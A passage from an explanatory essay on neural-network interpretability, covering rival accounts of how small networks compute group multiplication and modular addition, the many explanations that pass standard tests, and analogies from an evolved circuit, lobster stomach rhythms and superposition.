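Each network received two rearrangements of five objects and learned to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in order. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible ordered pairs. Mathematicians call the set of rearrangements a group, because combining any two gives another one and each can be undone. The numbers that Nanda's network added modulo 113 also form a group.

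Three cards are enough to explain the disagreement. They have six possible rearrangements, or shuffles. One leaves every card in place, three swap two cards, and two move all three cards round in a cycle.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks use representation theory, in which a matrix, or table of numbers, stands for each member of a group. If the three card positions are the corners of an equilateral triangle, a cycle turns the triangle and a swap flips it over. A two-by-two matrix describes each movement, and multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for doing one after the other.

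On this reading, the network looks up two matrices and multiplies them. It then tests each possible answer by undoing that answer and adding the two numbers on the diagonal of the resulting matrix. If the answer is right, the triangle is back where it started and the sum is 2. If the triangle is still turned, the sum is −1, and if it is still flipped, the sum is 0. The clock that adds modulo 113 works the same way, with turns of a circle.

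Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, argued that the networks use cosets instead. A coset here is a set of shuffles that all send the card in one position to the same final position, such as the two shuffles that move the card in position 1 to position 3. There are nine cosets, one for each pair of starting and final positions. Once the network has computed which cosets contain the combined shuffle, only one answer fits. A candidate's score is the number of cards it puts in the right place.

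| Difference between the candidate and the right answer | Score from matrices | Score from cosets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| A swap | 0 | 1 |
| A cycle | −1 | 0 |

The coset score is always 1 higher than the matrix score. Adding 1 to every candidate's score can't change the winner, so we can't tell from the network's outputs which method it uses. Chughtai and colleagues had found that two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in one network's output scores. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets would also produce scores that correlate with those representations, which weakens what had looked like strong evidence for matrices.

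### What separated the two readings

Stander and colleagues looked for better evidence by examining single units in 228 networks. The input to nearly every unit took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. For most units, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total variation.

We can see how such a unit works with three cards. Suppose it helps to settle whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 3. The first shuffle moves that card to some position p, and the second shuffle moves whatever is in some position q to position 3. The card therefore ends up in position 3 exactly when p and q are the same. Now give the three positions the values v = 1, 0 and −1, and let the unit compute

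activity = v(p) − v(q), or 0 if that is negative

If the unit is active, p and q differ, so the card does not end up in position 3. If the unit is inactive, either p and q are the same or v(p) is lower than v(q). A second unit with the signs reversed can distinguish these two cases.

This account leads to the odd prediction that the network should improve if each unit gave the size of the difference regardless of its sign, because one unit could then replace two. When Stander and colleagues made this change to 128 trained networks, the average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

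The experiment was less decisive than it looks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe and got results in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues also found a structure that both earlier teams had missed, a small set of points in the networks' weights that the matrices move onto one another. For three cards, these would be the corners of the triangle. In a network trained on rearrangements of four objects, the points formed a tetrahedron. Each unit's values are the heights of these points along some direction. For example, if one corner of the triangle is level with its centre, the heights of the three corners are in the proportion 1, 0, −1, as in the unit above. When the triangle moves, the matrices describe the motion and the cosets describe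 which corner went where.

The combined account also fills in details that the coset account left open. The network needs a unit for every ordered pair of points, which makes nine for a triangle, and all of these units must measure height in the same direction. We can then calculate the score of any answer. Cancel the two shuffles against the candidate, see what movement of the triangle remains, and add up the height gained by the corners that rise:

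score = constant − fixed multiple of the total height gained

If the candidate is right, nothing moves and no corner rises. Any movement raises at least one corner, so the right answer is always selected.

Wu and colleagues measured how complete each explanation was by turning it into a proof about the network's accuracy. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network. It then calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others in the copy, and how far the real network's scores could be from the copy's. Wherever the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right. They ran the program on 100 networks trained on five objects.

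| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not reported |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for the combined account conceals large differences between networks. The program guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them and nothing for about half. In many of the failures, the units did not share a direction or some pairs of points had no unit, so the account is not true of every network that learns this task. The 0 percent for cosets is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a less cautious way of turning that account into a proof might have given a better guarantee.

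The combined account also explains a result that it was not designed to explain. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks learned one representation far more often than another whose matrices were the same size. The common one needs only 5 points, and therefore 25 units, while the other needs 10 points and 100 units. This supports the account in the same way as the cut in the canned olives.

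### How many explanations pass the usual tests?

The matrices and cosets turned out to be partial descriptions of one mechanism. In other networks, the explanations that pass every test may contradict one another. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the passing explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same.

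Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

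The other strategy is to propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks, for each input, whether it is 1 while the other is 0. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activity between runs. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

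As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of units, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

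So many explanations fit partly because of the vocabulary used to state them. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will call it an "or" gate, and one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will call it an "and" gate. Both readings count as valid, but "this unit adds its inputs" describes it better than either. The circuit-first test is also lenient, because it can accept a sub-network that computes XOR by itself even if the intact network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should have to justify leaving out the rest of the network.

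Neither point removes the problem. Both algorithms passed the swapping test in the intact network, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there were no new cases where they could differ. A larger task would provide more cases. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This response is reasonable for a researcher who only wants to control the network's behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular unit is for, since its function differs between the rival explanations.

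### When the map does the work

In the swapping test from causal abstraction, the information to be swapped is often spread over many units, so researchers usually apply a mathematical map to the activity, swap part of the result, and then reverse the map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test becomes meaningless if the map can be arbitrarily complex, because under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task will then match any network that performs it.

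A toy case shows why. Suppose a network sees four coins and answers "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. One of its early layers only stores the four faces and compares nothing. A researcher proposes that this layer already carries whether the first two coins match, and uses this map:

| Stored faces of the first pair | After the map |
|---|---|
| heads, heads | match, heads |
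| heads, tails | differ, heads |
| tails, tails | match, tails |
| tails, heads | differ, tails |

In one run, the coins are heads, heads, heads, tails, and the network outputs "no". The researcher replaces "match" with "differ", taken from another run. Applied in reverse, her map turns "differ, heads" into heads, tails. The later layers now receive heads, tails, heads, tails and output "yes", as her algorithm predicts. Every other swap will succeed too, although her map compared the coins and the layer never did.

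A colleague could instead propose that the layer encodes whether the first three coins include an odd number of heads. This also leads to a correct algorithm, because the right answer is "yes" whenever the total number of heads is even. With a different map, the colleague's swaps would all succeed too.

The proof assumes that the layer keeps different inputs distinct and has some state that produces each answer. An untrained network can meet both conditions, because random weights still give different inputs different activity. The theorem covers only networks that perform the task, so Sutter and colleagues ran experiments on untrained ones. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a flexible enough map,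 activity swaps in randomly initialised language models gave the predicted name 100 percent of the time.

The natural response is to restrict the map. If it can only rotate or reflect the activity, for example, it can't produce the coin table, because whether two faces match can't be computed as a weighted sum of them. As expected of a good test, maps restricted in this way came close to a perfect score only after the language models were fully trained, roughly in step with the models' own ability. But the restriction assumes that networks store information in a form these maps can find, and researchers have found some information that networks store differently. The restricted maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may still have done part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose the restriction case by case.

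### Sensible descriptions of random networks

Methods that don't start with a guess about the algorithm have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used sparse dictionary learning to look for features in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They did the same in copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

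They judged the features with a common automatic method. Another language model read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It then had to use the description to tell whether the words marked in other examples were the ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals.

The method could fail, though. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random input each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent code. The descriptions then did little better than chance.

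Features in the random copies tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models responded to wider ranges of words. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activity, which is higher when the activity is spread over more words. The scores did not reflect this difference. A random network still treats the same word similarly each time it appears, so a feature can track that word, and "active on the word *river*" is an easy description to get right.

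The descriptions of the random networks' features could be accurate. But these networks had not been trained, so their features had no selected function, and a high score for a description is therefore not evidence that a feature has one. Features in trained models may still be useful, and Heap and colleagues accept that some clearly reflect what the model has learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such findings to a well-known embarrassment in neuroscience, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time identified regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan contains thousands of small volumes, and some will pass almost any test by chance. If there are 8,000 volumes and noise passes the test one time in a thousand, about eight will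 appear to respond.

Interpretability researchers also search through thousands of parts, and the paper notes that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. This is sound advice, but a random network is only one alternative. An explanation that fits the trained network better than it fits a random one could still be worse than another explanation of the trained network.

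### Has the researcher found the function or supplied it?

If a map can match any algorithm to any network, it will produce a match whichever function is correct, so in the odds formula, finding a match doesn't change the relative odds of the functions. A match is evidence for an explanation only if the explanation had a real chance of not matching the network.

Testing a flexible map on new inputs can help show whether it has found a step in the network's own procedure. Sutter and colleagues trained such a map on sentences with one set of names, but it did badly on sentences with different names. If it had found a step in the procedure, it should have worked for any names the network could handle. The same sort of map did well on new sentences that reused the old names, so the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters.

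An explanation of what training produced should also fail on an untrained network, as the coset explanation does. In the network whose training Stander and colleagues followed most closely, knowing a permutation's coset at first revealed almost nothing about the units' activity. The coset pattern then appeared rapidly as the network learned the task.

Explanations should also be compared by their length relative to how much they predict. A table listing the answers to all 14,400 questions about five objects predicts every answer but doesn't explain how the network finds them. A fair comparison has to include the map in the explanation's length. With thirty coins instead of four, a map written out as a table could need more than a billion rows.

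Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed to match a network to an algorithm became simpler during training. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect matches from the start, when the model could not do the task. Later, maps with one or two layers were enough, and by the end a restricted map was almost enough. The algorithm was the same throughout, so the network had probably begun to do computation that the map did at first.

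These tests can still leave more than one explanation. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had both the representation pattern and the coset pattern, including those for which their own account failed. Training did produce both patterns, but neither was enough to prove that a network would give the right answers. Trying to write a short proof showed what was missing and which networks no one yet understands.

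## Why can a known function leave the parts obscure?

Someone who learns that a device pits olives can soon see what its ring and lever are for. If knowing the purpose is enough to understand the parts, the same should be true of other systems whose function nobody disputes. We can test this on an electronic circuit, a lobster's stomach and several small neural networks.

### A chip that evolved to tell two tones apart

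Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a circuit that nobody designed. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 array of cells on a chip that software can rewire. Each cell could compute a simple logical function, such as "and", and pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 binary digits determined what the 100 cells did.

The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. An engineer would time the input with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

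His program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the resulting circuit by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. Strings with higher scores left more offspring, each with two or three random changes on average. The best circuit in the first generation put out five volts whatever the input, and after 220 generations the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right apart from rare spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100.

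Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding as many as possible at constant values without harming the behaviour. He counted only 32 cells in the working circuit. But a few cells mattered even though no chain of wires led from them to the output. Holding one of these constant badly impaired the behaviour, although no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

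He and a colleague later explained part of this. The input stays high for 500 microseconds at a time with the slower tone and 50 with the faster one, so the circuit has to distinguish long pulses from short ones. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, most of the gates settle into a fixed state and stay there until it ends. Yet 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ends, the output is correct for its length, so something must have recorded the length while the gates were idle. They monitored the power consumption, probed the circuit's loops and built a detector for very brief signals, but found no activity during the pulse. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could distinguish the tones.

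The researchers got a clue from the circuit's first ancestor to respond to the tones. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. One part of the final circuit does something similar, and the other parts turn the oscillation into a steady output. This process depends on precise delays between the parts, and the mysterious cells lie on or beside the paths of the signals that travel between them. Changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells, so the cells probably fine-tune the timing. The researchers never identified what records the pulse's length. Their best guess was a stray electrical charge that slowly builds up or drains away.

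Knowing the function made it possible to tell that the diagram was missing a timer, but not where the timer was. Thompson, like Dennett, points out that engineers isolate the parts of a design from one another. That isolation is why a simulation based only on the wiring of the 6502 could run video games. But Thompson's program rewarded any physical effect that improved the score, whether or not it appeared on a wiring diagram. When he moved the final circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent.

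### Half a million ways to make one rhythm

A small cluster of neurons controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists know how these neurons connect and what rhythms they produce. In one of these rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, a group of pacemaker cells fires a burst and inhibits two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, LP recovers first and fires, followed by PY, and the cycle repeats.

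Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set the circuit's conductances, which measure how easily current flows through a synapse or through the channels in a cell's membrane. They simulated a version with three neurons and seven synapses. Four synapses could have five different strengths and three could have six. There were also five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their membrane conductances. The number of possible circuits was

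5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000

and the team simulated all of them. About 20 percent fired in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters, and accepted a circuit only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent.

The surviving models included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength the team had tried, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals.

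This makes it harder to say what a single conductance is for. Suppose, to simplify, that the rhythm depends on the product of two conductances and works when that product is from 14 to 18. One lobster has conductances of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. If an experimenter reduces the first conductance by 1, the first lobster's product falls to 8 and its rhythm fails, while the second's falls only to 14 and its rhythm continues. The same conductance looks essential in one animal and barely relevant in the other. Averaging the two animals gives conductances of 5 and 5, and the rhythm fails because their product, 25, is too high. Jorge Golowasch, Eve Marder and colleagues reported in 2002 that averaging failed in a similar way in a model neuron.

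Saying what one conductance does therefore requires specifying the others. Some broader claims still hold, such as that the pacemaker's own period largely determines the period of the rhythm. The pacemaker also inhibits each of the other neurons through a fast synapse and a slow one. In the working circuits, the fast synapse onto LP tended to be strong and the slow one weak, while the slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong. This combination lets LP recover before PY. Making LP fire first depends on several synapses together, and no single strength is right for it.

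The simulations show which circuits would work, but lobsters might use only a narrow range of them. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, used their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits vary so much. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same conductance in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. That range is much smaller than in the simulations, but it is enough to cause the problem with the two lobsters. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, also argued from experiments that synapses can make up for differences in how excitable neurons are.

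A real circuit also has to keep working when chemicals such as dopamine change its neurons, which might rule out many of the settings. When a later simulation included this requirement, the circuits that met it still differed widely in some of their conductances.

### Two ways to find that 8 + 6 = 2

If it is 8 o'clock now, it will be 2 o'clock in six hours. Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on this kind of arithmetic placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the clock and reported that similar networks used a different method, the pizza.

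The networks added modulo 59, but twelve numbers are enough to show the difference. If 12 is at 0 degrees and each later number is 30 degrees further round, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. To add 8 and 6, the clock adds their angles to get 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the position of 2.

The pizza averages the two points instead:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.500 | −0.866 |
| 6 | −1.000 | 0 |
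| Midpoint | −0.750 | −0.433 |

The midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7, although the answer is 2. Whenever two numbers add up to 2, their midpoint lies on the line through 1 and 7, and every other answer has its own line through the centre. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, as if the circle were a pizza cut into narrow slices.

It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily, whereas the clock has to multiply. In the simplest version the network calculates

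u = |x| − |y| = 0.317

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = 0.612

and gives each answer c the score u cos(30c°) + v sin(30c°). The answer 2 scores 0.69, ahead of 3 with 0.61 and 1 with 0.58. Trained networks use a longer version of this calculation. Their score for the right answer is close to the cosine of half the angle between the two numbers, ignoring its sign, so it depends on how far apart the numbers are. The clock's score does not:

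| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza method fails on 10 + 4 because those numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, but 9 + 3 has a different answer, 12. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to it. The network reduces this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent.

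In that network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from each main circle, and the clock formula for about 75 percent. The network gave equal attention to both numbers. Another network, which had learned how to distribute its attention, fitted the clock formula better. The team could shift networks from one method to the other by mixing the two kinds of attention in different proportions. All of these networks got every test sum right. Only about a third of the single-layer networks that did so arranged their numbers in circles, so many used neither method in its standard form.

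Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They took one published network of each kind and analysed all the units with the same frequency together, rather than one by one. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed nearly the same flat disc, which is what adding the two positions produces. They also trained 703 networks of four designs and compared which sums activated each unit most. By this measure, the supposed clocks and pizzas were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally.

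This is strong evidence about the early stage of the calculation, since it comes partly from the networks the argument was first about. But networks that share an early stage can still differ in later ones. Zhong's team had measured how little the scores depended on the distance between the numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. A shared disc doesn't by itself explain that difference.

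*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by some of the same researchers, describes the clock and the pizza as versions of one more general strategy. Each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on its own circle, and these sets overlap at the right answer. The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks fit this prediction well. So an analysis of the task can predict something about the whole network, but it leaves open how a particular group of units narrows the answer down, which is what the clock and the pizza are supposed to explain.

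### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks whose outputs match at every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and a program bred new images from the networks that had drawn them. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The networks started small and grew, because the program could add units and connections as well as change weights. One of them eventually drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw exactly the same skull.

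The input is just a position, so plotting a unit's activity at every pixel shows its contribution as a picture. The evolved network built its image of a skull from orderly patterns that later units reused. The trained network produced the same image, but its units showed a jumble of patterns.

Two networks can draw the same symmetrical skull in different ways. Let x be the horizontal position measured from the middle of the picture, and suppose that a unit in one network computes exp(−x²). Its value is the same at −3 and 3, so if later units get their horizontal information only from this unit, whatever they draw is symmetrical, and changing one of their weights alters both eyes equally. Another network could produce an identical picture using separate sets of units for the left and right eyes. Changing a weight in that network might alter only one eye.

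Kumar and colleagues call a representation "fractured" if it handles one concept in several disconnected pieces like this. They call it "entangled" if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the foliage behind it. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults, including in large models. In the evolved skull, by contrast, a single weight could open and close the mouth.

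The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the evolved networks differed from the trained ones in several ways: they changed by a different process, had no fixed target, and grew gradually. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a fixed target to have similar effects, and they don't blame gradient descent itself. A network that draws one picture is also very different from a language model.

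They expected some readers to doubt whether the finding matters. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adopts the hypothesis and restates it in causal terms, saying that two representations can be equivalent on everything we observe but respond differently when we intervene. The restatement is useful, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in large models, and the evidence from Anthropic's workspace experiments is mixed. Claude's separate representations of a line's length look fractured, but its concept of France seems largely unified, since a single swap changed several answers about the country.

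### Units that share the work

Training can also give a network good reason to mix jobs together. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting each unit serve several of them. Suppose that a network has two units and has to keep track of three features. It can represent them as three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
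| B | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.866 |

To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activities by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only A is present, the readings are correct: 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If B and C are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When each feature appears independently one time in a hundred, B and C coincide only one time in ten thousand, so the saving may well be worth the occasional error. But there is no single answer to what unit 2 is for.

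Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks of this kind in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022). A network that had to pass five features through two units kept only the two most important if all the features were usually present, but stored all five if the features were rare. Researchers use sparse dictionary learning to try to recover such features after training.

OpenAI researchers have tried to prevent the mixing instead. In "Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits" (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each unit could affect only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they removed every part the model did not need for that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally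 well.

One task was to end a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. One unit detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head carried this information to the end of the quotation. In another task, the model decided how many brackets to close by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text. The researchers predicted that a longer text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did.

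So a network can learn to keep its parts more separate if training limits the number of connections. But these models needed a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Studying them also doesn't explain how ordinary models work, since those may perform the same tasks differently.

### Separate parts with separate jobs

Someone could make an olive-pitter from one strip of spring steel by bending it at random over thousands of trials and keeping the bends that removed more pits. Squeezing the finished strip would grip the olive and drive out the pit, and the strip would then spring open again. A shopper who learned what it was for could use it straight away, but she couldn't say which bend holds the olive, because every bend affects the grip, the push and the reopening.

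The olive-pitter in the antique shop is easier to understand because its maker divided the task into steps and gave each to a different part. The parts also fail in different ways. The olive rolls away if the ring is missing, and the pit stays in if the blade is blunt. The shopper can therefore match each part to a step, and she could check the match by removing the part. In Thompson's chip or the lobster's stomach, this matching often fails because the effect of changing one part depends heavily on the others.

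Devices that nobody designed can also have separate parts, as the fly's turning neurons show. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated circuits and found that modules appeared when the goal kept switching between tasks with shared subproblems, but rarely when it stayed fixed. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson got modules with a fixed goal by penalising connections, much as Gao's team later did with language models. Whether a device's purpose explains its parts may therefore depend on whether something in its history kept their jobs separate.
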